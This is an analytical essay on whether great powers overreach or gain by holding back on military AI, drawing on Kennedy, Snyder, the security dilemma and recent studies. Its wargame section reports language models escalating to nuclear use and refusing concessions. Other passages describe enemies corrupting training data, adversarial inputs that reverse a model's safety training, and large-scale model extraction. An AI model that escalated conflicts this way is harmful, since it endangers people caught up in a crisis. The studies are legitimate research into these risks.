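# Overreach and Restraint in Great-Power Competition over Military AI

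## What does it mean to overreach or hold back with military AI?

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for targeting, intelligence, planning, logistics, cyber operations or the control of weapons. The United States and China both treat it as central to their future strength. Both are great powers, meaning states whose military and economic weight shapes the security of most others. Analysts disagree about how fast great powers should adopt military AI. Some think a power that hurries can end up weaker, to the benefit of a rival that takes its time. Others think the slower rival falls behind. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing how armed forces use AI and what each side means by going too far or holding back.

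### What armed forces use AI for

Armed forces collect more satellite images, intercepted messages and drone video than people can look through, and much of military AI's work is picking out the parts that deserve a person's attention. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven for this purpose in April 2017, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). The software company Palantir later took over the project, and NATO now uses the resulting Maven Smart System. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems combine satellite imagery, intercepts and drone footage to help choose targets. When Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, it used another Palantir product to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence and guide long-range strikes on Russian positions. Mishra and colleagues call the effect notable,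 though they do not separate the software's contribution from that of the weapons.

Most of these are decision-support systems, which sort information or propose actions but leave the decision to a human commander. Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without real-time human supervision. Militaries also use AI for other tasks. A planning program called DART helped the US military move people and supplies in the 1990s, and newer programs forecast when equipment will need repair. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate simulated battles. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

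An army that owns the best AI model may not use it well. Adopting a technology, or putting it into regular use across a force, takes longer than acquiring it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, illustrates the difference with the aircraft carrier. The British Navy invented it in 1918, but the British were the world's best at fighting with battleships and saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs and on how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it, for instance by changing what the force sees as its main job or by threatening the standing of its fighter pilots. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which are used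 in many other technologies, and this makes the organisational side matter more. Private firms also build most of the leading models, and states can license them. A country could therefore lead the world in AI research while its army made little use of AI, and a country that trails in research could use it better.

### Four kinds of overreach

A state overreaches when it pursues an advantage so fast or so far that it ends up weaker or less secure than if it had moved more slowly. The comparison is with what the same state could have done instead, so a state can field a system years before anyone else and still have overreached. A setback that would have happened whatever the state did is not overreach.

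One way to overreach is to field systems before they are reliable. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads. The torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy did not fix the faults until late 1943. An army that trained its target-recognition software on desert images and then used it in a forest would be taking a similar risk.

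Overconfidence can also lead a state to start a war or widen one. In *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder describes Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, a Japanese staff officer who helped bring about the occupation of Manchuria. Ishiwara thought all-out war with the United States was inevitable, yet he counted on the Americans not to intervene while Japan seized, piece by piece, the resources it needed to fight that war.

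A build-up may provoke rivals into arming or forming alliances. In Snyder's account, Germany's naval strategists before the First World War believed that Britain would use its fleet to strangle German trade but would not seriously resist a German attempt to catch up at sea. Britain responded by building more battleships and settling its colonial quarrels with France and Russia.

Finally, a state can spend more than the gain is worth. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1988), the historian Paul Kennedy compares American aircraft purchases under President Carter with those of President Reagan's first four years. Spending rose by more than 75 percent, but the number of planes rose by only 9 percent. The new planes were more advanced, so the money was not simply lost, but Kennedy worried that a force with so few of them could not replace its losses in a long war.

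One programme may do several of these things at once, but each needs its own evidence. Test records help show whether a system is reliable, but judging whether it frightened a neighbour requires looking at that neighbour's budgets and alliances.

### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint means choosing not to field, use or exploit a capability that a state has or could have. A state that is slow because it cannot get the chips or trained staff is not exercising restraint, though it can look that way from abroad.

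A state can show restraint by fielding military AI cautiously. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, including reliability, which calls for defined uses and testing, and governability, which calls for a way to switch a system off. A state can also promise not to exploit superiority. For example, a power whose software could track a rival's missile submarines might keep that ability but pledge never to hunt them, because the rival depends on them to deter an attack. Or rivals can agree on limits that bind them all. Mishra and colleagues find no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping frameworks without legal force. The European Union's AI Act is legally binding but excludes systems intended exclusively for military use.

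A state can be cautious in one of these senses and aggressive in another, so calling it cautious means little without saying what it is cautious about. One army might spend five years testing a drone swarm and then use it to seize a neighbour's island, while another might rush half-tested software into its supply depots without threatening anyone. Real governments also mix caution and aggression. The American principles of 2020 were still on record in 2025, when President Trump's executive order on AI in general made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. In 2022 China submitted a paper to the United Nations urging safety and control in military AI, two years after its leaders had affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology throughout the armed forces, as part of their plan to modernise the military by 2035.

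### The security dilemma

States would find restraint easier if they could be sure of one another's intentions. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* lists the ordinary moves that set it off: building armaments, putting forces on alert, and forming alliances. Each is a sensible precaution for the state that takes it but makes other states less safe.

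Suppose a state fears a surprise attack and, to get early warning, builds software that searches satellite images for a rival's mobile missile launchers. The rival learns of the software but cannot know its purpose, since an attacker could use the same list of positions. No authority stands above the two states to punish an aggressor, so the rival prepares for an attack. It hides its launchers, cuts the time its crews need to fire, and starts its own search program. The first state sees missiles disappear and launch times shrink, concludes that it was right to be afraid, and builds more. Neither government ever wanted a war, but both have spent a good deal, and a false alarm is now more dangerous than it was at the start.

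Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, models the choice between arming and holding back as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two states. Each state most prefers to arm while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual arming, and least prefers to hold back alone. Arming therefore leaves a state better off whatever its rival does, so both arm, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

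Jervis thinks states can avoid this outcome. He argues that they cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm, exploiting others would gain them little, mutual restraint would benefit them greatly, mutual arming would harm them greatly, and each expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also more likely when defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. But offensive and defensive software are hard to tell apart. Horowitz observes that tagging holiday photographs and analysing drone video for Project Maven are essentially the same task, so an outsider who knows what a program can do still does not know what an army intends to do with it.

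### Kennedy on overstretch, Snyder on the myths behind it

The idea that a great power can weaken itself by reaching for more strength has two standard modern statements, and neither concerns AI.

In Kennedy's theory, states need wealth to support military power, and they usually need military power to acquire and protect wealth. A state that diverts too much of its resources from creating wealth to military purposes is likely to weaken over the longer term. Conquests and costly wars bring a similar danger because they may cost more than they are worth, and the danger becomes acute when the state's economy is already declining relative to others. Kennedy's early example is the Habsburg dynasty, which ruled Spain and Austria and for about 150 years after 1500 seemed close to dominating Europe. Its monarchs had great resources, but they fought repeated wars until their armies were too large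 for the economy to support.

Kennedy applied the idea to the United States under the name "imperial overstretch," arguing that American interests and obligations around the world had grown far larger than the country's power to defend them all at once. In the mid-1980s the United States had roughly the same obligations as a quarter-century earlier, but a much smaller share of the world's output and military spending. The prediction readers took from this fared poorly at first, because the Soviet Union was the superpower that collapsed. A retrospective in the New Statesman (2023) acknowledges that the book might have missed its moment if it had come out in 1991. But Kennedy had written of a risk, and had judged that Soviet problems were probably far worse than American ones.

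He also gives the opposite warning. In the Crimean War, the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War, he writes, the societies that failed to modernise their armed forces lost. The book supports the fear of falling behind about as well as it supports the fear of overspending.

Kennedy explains why overextension harms states, and Snyder asks why governments do it anyway. Snyder starts with what he calls the central myth of empire, the belief that a state can be safe only by expanding. This belief rests on three assumptions: that gains and losses accumulate, so the loss of one outpost leads to the loss of the next; that the attacker has the advantage; and that threats make other states more compliant. Together they produce a strange picture of the enemy as implacable yet too weak or irresolute to resist.

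Snyder argues that the myth lasts because of domestic politics. Groups such as an industry, a military service or a ministry each want some piece of expansion or armament. None can get its way alone, so they trade support, and the coalition ends up pursuing more than any one member asked for. Its leaders justify the result by saying that national survival requires it. In time many of them and the public come to believe this, and evidence that the policy is making the country less safe no longer changes their minds. Germany and Japan went furthest. Soviet leaders held similar beliefs about the United States but drew back when events contradicted them.

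Snyder tests this explanation against two others, realism and misperception, in five countries: Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. He studied them at the height of their expansion. That choice suits a book about the causes of overexpansion, but it can't show how often bold policies succeed.

The security dilemma and Snyder's theory point to different remedies. Two states in a security dilemma may both be reasoning well but lack assurance about each other. A government that believes Snyder's myths is reasoning badly, and reassurance from abroad may do little to change that, since the groups that profit from the myths are at home. For military AI, Kennedy's argument applies mainly to spending and Snyder's to overconfidence and provocation. Neither helps much with fielding unreliable systems, the kind of overreach that depends most on the technology itself.

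### The claim and its conditions

The disputed claim is that aggressive adopters of military AI risk overreach while cautious rivals gain. An aggressive adopter is a state that fields military AI widely before it has good evidence that the systems work, or that uses an early lead to press its rivals. A cautious rival could do the same but chooses not to. "Risk" means a higher probability, so one aggressive adopter's success or failure would not settle the claim. "Gain" means a better position relative to the adopter, though the cautious state might still be worse off than before.

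The first half of the claim compares a state with what it would have been had it gone slower, and the second half compares it with a rival. Several conditions must hold for both halves to be true, and anyone who believes that the careful state simply falls behind has to deny at least one of them.

1. Speed itself does the harm. The same state on a slower course would have avoided the faulty system, the misjudged war, the hostile alliance or the wasted money.
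2. The harm exceeds what early adoption brings, including experience. An army that fields early also learns early, and if it repairs its mistakes faster than others can copy its successes, its loss is temporary.
3. The rival can learn by watching and adopt later. Horowitz expects AI that comes from commercial research to spread quickly, which would shorten any first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from fielding a capability first. Applications that come out of military laboratories, or that need enormous computing power, would be harder to copy.
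4. The rival's forces can put the delay to use. Waiting trains nobody, and a navy that watches others work out the aircraft carrier still has to reorganise itself around one.
5. The rival comes through the interval safely. If the early adopter gains a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime, a lead so large that it can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, the lessons arrive too late.
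6. The adopter's loss is the rival's relative gain. An accident that drew both into war could ruin the two together, and an expensive contest might profit some third state.
7. The rival's caution is of the kind that avoids the harm in question. A state that tests its software patiently while menacing its neighbours may escape the faulty systems and still face the hostile alliance.

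## How can adopting military AI early weaken a state?

Writers on military AI describe several ways that rushing to adopt it can itself weaken a state. Operators may keep trusting systems that fail in conditions nobody tested. A force may come to depend on tools that its enemy can attack. Leaders may convince themselves that the next war will be short, and crises may move too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Each account meets a similar reply, that an army can lose just as badly by underrating a new technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), the US military is still early in adopting AI and risks both overestimating and underestimating it.

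### Failures outside the test range

Armies have little data about war on which to train AI systems. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the available data are biased, because sensors cover some places better than others and enemies deceive. An army tests a system under the conditions it can arrange, then uses it in different ones. The software still produces answers in the same format, often with the same apparent confidence, so nothing on the screen shows the operator that conditions have changed.

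The harm depends on how the operator responds to the software's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. Suppose an analyst has learned on the training range that one in twenty of the software's proposed targets is wrong. Among two hundred proposals a day she expects about ten bad ones, so she stops looking once she has found ten. In unfamiliar terrain the error rate rises to one in five. Forty proposals are now wrong, and thirty of them get past her, even though nobody has broken a rule and a person has approved every target.

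An early adopter is more exposed to errors by an AI system because it has had less time to gather data from different places and its operators have had less time to see the system fail. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects that as armed forces hand over more tasks, people will be unable to supervise everything the machines do and will have to trust them. Even sceptical operators can let errors through when they cannot check everything. CNAS nonetheless wants the United States to adopt AI faster, provided that people keep control of it.

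Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that haste also lowers the standard a system has to meet. During the Cold War, the American engineer Chauncey Starr studied how much risk the public would accept from nuclear power and proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have filled the gap with looser standards of their own, which they justify by pointing to a race with China, and that this may put the United States at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is still a prediction, though the lack of an agreed limit is easy to confirm.

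Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, grants in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that AI could make war more discriminate by reducing the effects of fear, anger and fatigue. She also describes the opposite of automation bias, in which soldiers trust nothing the machine produces and can't act at all. An army that shelves a useful tool because it sometimes fails keeps all the human errors the tool would have prevented. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a benchmark for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection is strongest where many units run the same software, since every copy can misread the same camouflage at once, while human analysts would make a variety of mistakes.

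### Dependence on tools an enemy can attack

Military AI that works well can also weaken the force that adopts it. A commander with good targeting software moves staff out of the old targeting cell, stops drilling the old procedure, and plans new units on the assumption that the software and its data links will be available. This reliance gives the enemy more reason to attack the software. Schneider expects enemies to target, manipulate and deceive the models, their training data and the people who use them, so that limitations that did little harm in the laboratory become dangerous in war. An enemy might jam the data link, put out decoys, or corrupt the data used to train the next version. If it can copy the model, it can search for blind spots at leisure. The force may then fight worse than it did before it had the software, because the people who knew the old procedure have gone.

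Losing the skills that AI replaces turns a setback into a lasting weakness. A force that keeps those skills loses only the AI system when an enemy jams it. But maintaining both the system and the skills takes money and training time, and a service that justified the system by promising to save staff will find it awkward to ask for them back.

Forgoing military AI leaves a force vulnerable in a different way. CNAS expects massive drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond by adopting more autonomy. An army without AI would have none to jam, but it could still lose to a swarm. Planners have to judge which weakness their enemy can better exploit, and the answer may differ between a rival with strong electronic warfare and one with cheap drones.

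### Plummer's case against reorganising yet

Morgan Plummer's December 2025 essay *The Case for Caution* applies the worry about dependence to the structure of the American armed forces. Plummer is a former Army officer and defence official who now works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He urges the Pentagon to use AI aggressively wherever it is ready, in intelligence, logistics, training and administration, but to hold off redesigning units and doctrine around it.

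The argument starts with two US Army reorganisations. In the 1950s the Army replaced its regimental structure with "atomic-ready" battle groups, a design known as the Pentomic Army, because it expected tactical nuclear weapons to define the next war. The weapons proved politically unusable and the battle groups too small for prolonged fighting. The reorganisation took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it had. In the early 2000s the Army began reorganising again, this time around automated and unmanned formations, under a programme called Future Combat Systems. The technology did not mature, and the cancelled programme cost tens of billions of dollars.

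Plummer concludes from such cases that the Pentagon usually overcorrects when it reorganizes around a technology that looks transformative. Showing that this is usual would also require counting the successes and the times a service held back and regretted it. Some of Plummer's examples also fit the claim badly. Precision weapons worked in the 1990s, although the military had to drop early concepts based on them. Plummer calls Air-Land Battle, the Army's late Cold War doctrine, arguably one of the most successful in modern American history, while criticizing its assumptions as too optimistic. The Pentomic Army failed partly for political reasons that have no obvious counterpart in software. Future Combat Systems is the closest precedent because the technology itself fell short.

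Plummer's next premise is that AI is too brittle for combat. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, simple camouflage can defeat computer vision, and in one test marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. The box test is an anecdote about one system, and Plummer gives no failure rates, but the general point has better support. The Council on Foreign Relations, which is more worried than Plummer about moving too slowly, reports research suggesting that there is not yet enough data to field a highly trustworthy autonomous sensor and firing network larger than Israel's Iron Dome. Plummer acknowledges with the "yet" in the subtitle that this premise could become obsolete as models improve, though enemies will keep inventing new ways to deceive them.

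The essay also gives little weight to how quickly private companies are adopting AI. Firms have cleaner data, no enemy is trying to fool their sensors, and they lose time or revenue when their systems fail. Plummer is right that their success is weak evidence of how AI will perform in combat. But this only removes one argument for adopting military AI quickly. An argument against doing so would need evidence from armies that have used AI in battle.

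The weakest premise is that AI's gains so far are evolutionary and therefore don't require new structures. The British Navy's experience with aircraft carriers suggests that gains can look modest because the organisation has not changed. Plummer's recommendations partly answer this objection. They include continual field experiments to help operators work out what a future doctrine would require, a multi-year fund to replace computer systems that date from the 1970s, and an independent attempt to break any AI system before it enters a "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

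Plummer does not estimate how much harm reorganising too late would do. Plummer requires extraordinary confidence before a reorganisation but none before a delay. This is defensible if undoing a bad reorganisation is harder than catching up after a late one. The Pentomic episode supports the claim that a bad reorganisation is hard to undo, but it does not show whether a force that waits can catch up.

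### Belief in a quick victory

Leaders who believe that software will win them a war easily could harm their state even if they leave its army unchanged. They hear plenty of claims that encourage this belief. For example, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has described the company's AI platform as "a weapon that will allow you to win," according to War on the Rocks.

Schneider thinks misplaced confidence may be the greatest danger of any emerging technology. New weapons rarely have a lasting effect on who can take and hold territory, but the belief that they will can tempt a government into a first strike or an offensive campaign. Her evidence comes from a wargame about cyber weapons with human players. The players were on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to calm the crisis or to win. The organisers then gave them a way to attack the enemy's nuclear command and communications,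 but told them it was unclear how extensive its effects would be or how long they would last. Players dismissed this uncertainty and overestimated the weapon, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most willing to use it.

People in a hopeless scenario may try any way out, so the game is better evidence about desperate leaders than about calm ones. Schneider gives two reasons to expect something similar from AI. Experiments with young teachers and inexperienced investors suggest that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability. Many AI systems also present uncertain advice as though it were certain. She fears that authoritarian rulers, who tend to distrust their officers, may come to rely on loyal software that flatters them. In Snyder's terms, the software would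 be another source repeating the myths of empire to the ruler. No one has yet shown this happening in a government.

Underestimating military AI can lead to the same reckless war, because a government that dismisses its enemy's drones and software will also expect to win quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that militaries which miss a technology's potential may hand a decisive advantage to opponents who adapt faster. Leaders who miss it will misjudge their odds as badly as those who believed exaggerated claims about AI. Being modest about their own systems protects leaders only if they also judge the enemy's accurately.

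### Less time to correct a mistake

Suppose a state adopts software that detects an attack and proposes a response within minutes, and its rival, afraid of being too slow, does the same. One day a sensor mistakes an exercise for an attack. Before the software, several people would have reviewed the report over several hours, and an officer might have asked why only one sensor had detected anything. Now the first state's forces move before anyone asks. The rival's software detects this real movement, and its commanders respond. By the time the first state finds the error, its rival really is preparing to fight. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* warns that AI could set off rapid, uncontrolled escalation of this kind, and that current rules may not sufficiently address the risk, although they increasingly stress human judgment.

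Speed does more damage when the information is also poor. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they see, even if it is well outside the nuclear system. Its examples include computer vision models such as Project Maven's. A government could therefore keep its promise to leave nuclear decisions to people while software shaped the information those people see.

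Some analysts doubt that AI makes crises more dangerous overall. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to affect the perceived risk of escalation. It does see a danger in attacks on a rival's algorithms, because a state that blinds its adversary might trigger a "dead hand," an automated system for launching nuclear weapons of the kind the Soviet Union developed. Schneider notes that AI can improve early warning. Earlier warning gives commanders more time to check whether a threat is real, so a state that rejected such software to preserve deliberation might have less time to deliberate. Whether AI shortens or lengthens a crisis depends a good deal on whether commanders use the extra time to check or to act sooner.

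### Language models in crisis wargames

Real crises that involve AI are rare, so researchers have tried to study escalation by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports an early attempt with five models. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The model that behaved most extremely was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to steer a model towards the answers they prefer.

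*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' play did not change significantly even when the prompt described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Newer models have long since superseded those used in both experiments.

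Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another, and copies of themselves, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower. Every turn, both sides forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was a small chance that the game would replace a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

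Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves, and no model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. It won no games without a deadline and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won three-quarters. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully isolate their effect. They also differ from the time pressure in a real command post, because they fixed the turn on which a losing side would finally lose but didn't reduce the time the model had to consider each move.

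Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models separate questions instead of running a continuous game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied the country the model was advising and, for some questions, added sentences that raised the pressure. They put every version to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of crisis prompts, and on 24 percent it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

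Payne's 95 percent and Jensen's 2 percent differ partly because of how nuclear use is counted. Payne counts games in which it happened at least once, and an average game had about 31 moves. If each move carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in almost half the games. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the models or the set-ups.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation in AI war games comes from how the games are set up. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The models avoided war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its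 own terms. League and Dawson made just a few runs of each version and say they cannot tell which change mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think training data explain more. They argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve but has much less on how to end a war or tolerate defeat. If League and Dawson are right, models could still escalate in military use, because a military staff always has an objective and would presumably include it in the prompt.

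### The counter-study, and what is missing from all of them

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think alarm about language models escalating conflicts is premature. They rebuilt the Stanford wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried remedies that an officer without technical training could apply. One was to lower the "temperature," a setting that controls how random the output is. Another was to tell the model to write private notes on de-escalation strategies before it acted. They ran each version ten times and scored the actions, from −2 for opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike.

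| Change to the model or prompt | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Notes on balancing objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions disappeared with the notes on de-escalation. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations, where both researchers work, uses the result to argue that critics have exaggerated the danger and that extreme scepticism could help less scrupulous competitors.

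Elbaum and Panter deliberately chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, and their result shows that some of the escalation in the earlier game was easy to remove. They acknowledge, however, that their game did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every match it played against another model. Commanders who saw their model yielding might delete the instruction. Wording can also increase escalation. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, sentences about a threat to national survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and use by about 8 percentage points. The Carnegie Council (2024) adds that developers could train a pacifist model but could not make it behave that way on every input. A few words of gibberish might be enough to reverse the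 tendency, and in a war some of the input comes from the enemy.

None of this shows what real commanders would do. In Payne's games, as in Elbaum and Panter's, the models chose alone. In a headquarters, a model would more likely draft options for an officer, who could reject them all, consult an ally or ask for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues did not offer their models such choices. They also collected no human answers, so their results can't show whether the models threaten nuclear war more readily than experts would. *Human vs. Machine* did include people, but it compared human teams with simulated ones and never gave a person a model's advice. To test for automation bias, researchers would need to put officers through the same crisis with and without a model's recommendations, and see whether those who received an escalatory option chose it more often. Jensen and colleagues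 list this kind of interaction as a subject for future work.

Some analysts would rather use AI models long before a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that large numbers of simulations could give leaders a much richer picture of how a crisis might unfold. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study escalation while keeping people in charge of launch decisions. If they are right, refusing to use the models would be a worse mistake than adopting them. But planners would first have to know the models' biases, because staff who have studied thousands of simulated crises in which nobody concedes may stop considering concession.

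## When does waiting help a rival, and when does it leave the rival behind?

An army that fields unreliable software suffers from its mistakes, but its rival gains only if it can learn from them and adopt the technology later with fewer problems. A state that waits and then copies what works has a second-mover advantage. Models and published tactics are fairly easy to copy or buy, but trained staff and records of how a system behaved in the field are much harder to get from somebody else. Most of the disagreement about waiting is over how much an army loses without such staff and records.

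### What a late adopter can copy or buy

A late adopter can copy uses that others have proved. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move forces quickly. As Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, other armies then reorganised to do the same. They could skip the combinations that didn't work, but France learned from Prussia's example by losing a war to it.

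A rival that waits can also learn from the leader's failures. An army that reads about marines hiding in a cardboard box to approach an autonomous weapon can try the same trick on its own sensors. But armies hide many of their worst failures. Waiting can save money as well. Horowitz notes that training a complex algorithm takes far more computing hardware than running the finished one. A state that obtains the trained algorithm later can avoid that larger expense.

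Language models can also be copied through distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher." *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) explains that the copier sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to give similar answers. This replaces much of the slow and expensive work of finding patterns in raw data, and it works even when the owner keeps the model itself secret, because the copier needs only the teacher's answers. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a model with similar skill at following instructions for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The Stanford team built on Llama, however, so the $600 did not cover training a model from scratch.

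In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre of CNAS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all caught foreign competitors extracting information from their models on a large scale. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason why Chinese models have nearly caught up. On the Arena leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index. The scores alone aren't enough to determine how much distillation contributed, because Chinese firms also do their own research.

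A rival can distil only the models it can access. Anthropic and OpenAI have held back some of their latest models for fear that criminals would use them for cyberattacks, which also slows copying. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to go further by placing staff inside AI companies to spot breakthroughs and arrange a period of exclusive military use before public release. Such delays would be temporary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best cyber abilities of that time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

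### Horowitz's forecast of fast diffusion

In 2018, Horowitz forecast from the history of earlier technologies that military AI with commercial roots would spread faster than purely military applications. Railways spread fast in the 19th century because merchants wanted to ship goods, and no army could keep an advantage in them for long. Stealth technology, which has only military uses, spread slowly. Software that coordinates a whole battle also has no obvious civilian counterpart, and battlefield software needs protection against hacking and spoofing that a shop's software does not. A rival could catch up in such software only by stealing it or by working out how to build it from what the rival could observe. Horowitz did not claim to know whether commercially rooted or purely military AI would matter more.

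So far the models themselves have followed the commercial path. Estimates put Chinese models about three to seven months behind the best American ones. Commercial models have also moved into work that Horowitz thought might stay military. American forces used AI to rank targets and plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, which Scharre thinks was probably the first significant use of language models on a battlefield.

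Horowitz expected finished algorithms to need little computing power, but today's most advanced models need a lot of it every time someone uses them. Two armies could therefore have equally good models, but one might be able to run far more copies. For this reason, Scharre supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, even though the restrictions have not kept its models far behind.

Horowitz himself now puts more weight on what happens after a model exists. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the current race. They complain that the Pentagon runs impressive pilot projects that never spread. Their example of success is CJADC2, a program that helps command centres combine data from many sources. It took eighteen months to reach a minimum working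 version and another six to deploy worldwide. Plumb used to head the office that led the program, so the praise is not neutral. But even this project, which its supporters consider fast, took two years, several times longer than the gap between the two countries' models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise compares the contest to a marathon to spread the technology rather than a sprint to invent one decisive system.

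### What a latecomer has to learn for itself

If models spread in months and armies take years to absorb them, a state loses little by having a slightly worse model but may lose a great deal by starting to reorganise late. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes the same comparison and argues that a lead of a few months is useless to a military that cannot put its models to use. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted there, thinks that once models are "good enough," the advantage passes to the side that deploys them faster, has better operational data, connects them to its command systems and is willing to use them in real work.

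Aircraft carriers show how hard reorganisation can be to copy. The purpose of carriers was clear after the Second World War, yet the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on it for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgment, was only starting to become competent. The difficult part was getting crews to launch and recover planes while working with the rest of the fleet, which they could not learn by watching another navy.

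Data from use are also hard to copy. An army that runs targeting software in the field can record the decoys that fooled it and the vehicles it mistook for tanks, then use those errors to train the next version. A rival can't get these records by distilling a public model, because public models weren't trained on them. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to keep feeding its models fresh data from theatres of war, with automated safety checks, to stay ahead of rivals who copy the public versions.

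Two US Army captains, Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald, argue in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the United States should accept risk now, as Tesla did with self-driving cars. Tesla released its system early and used data from its customers' driving to improve it, while some other companies kept their cars off public roads until they were safer. Smith and MacDonald write that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking," because a military that avoids small failures today would face a better-equipped China later.

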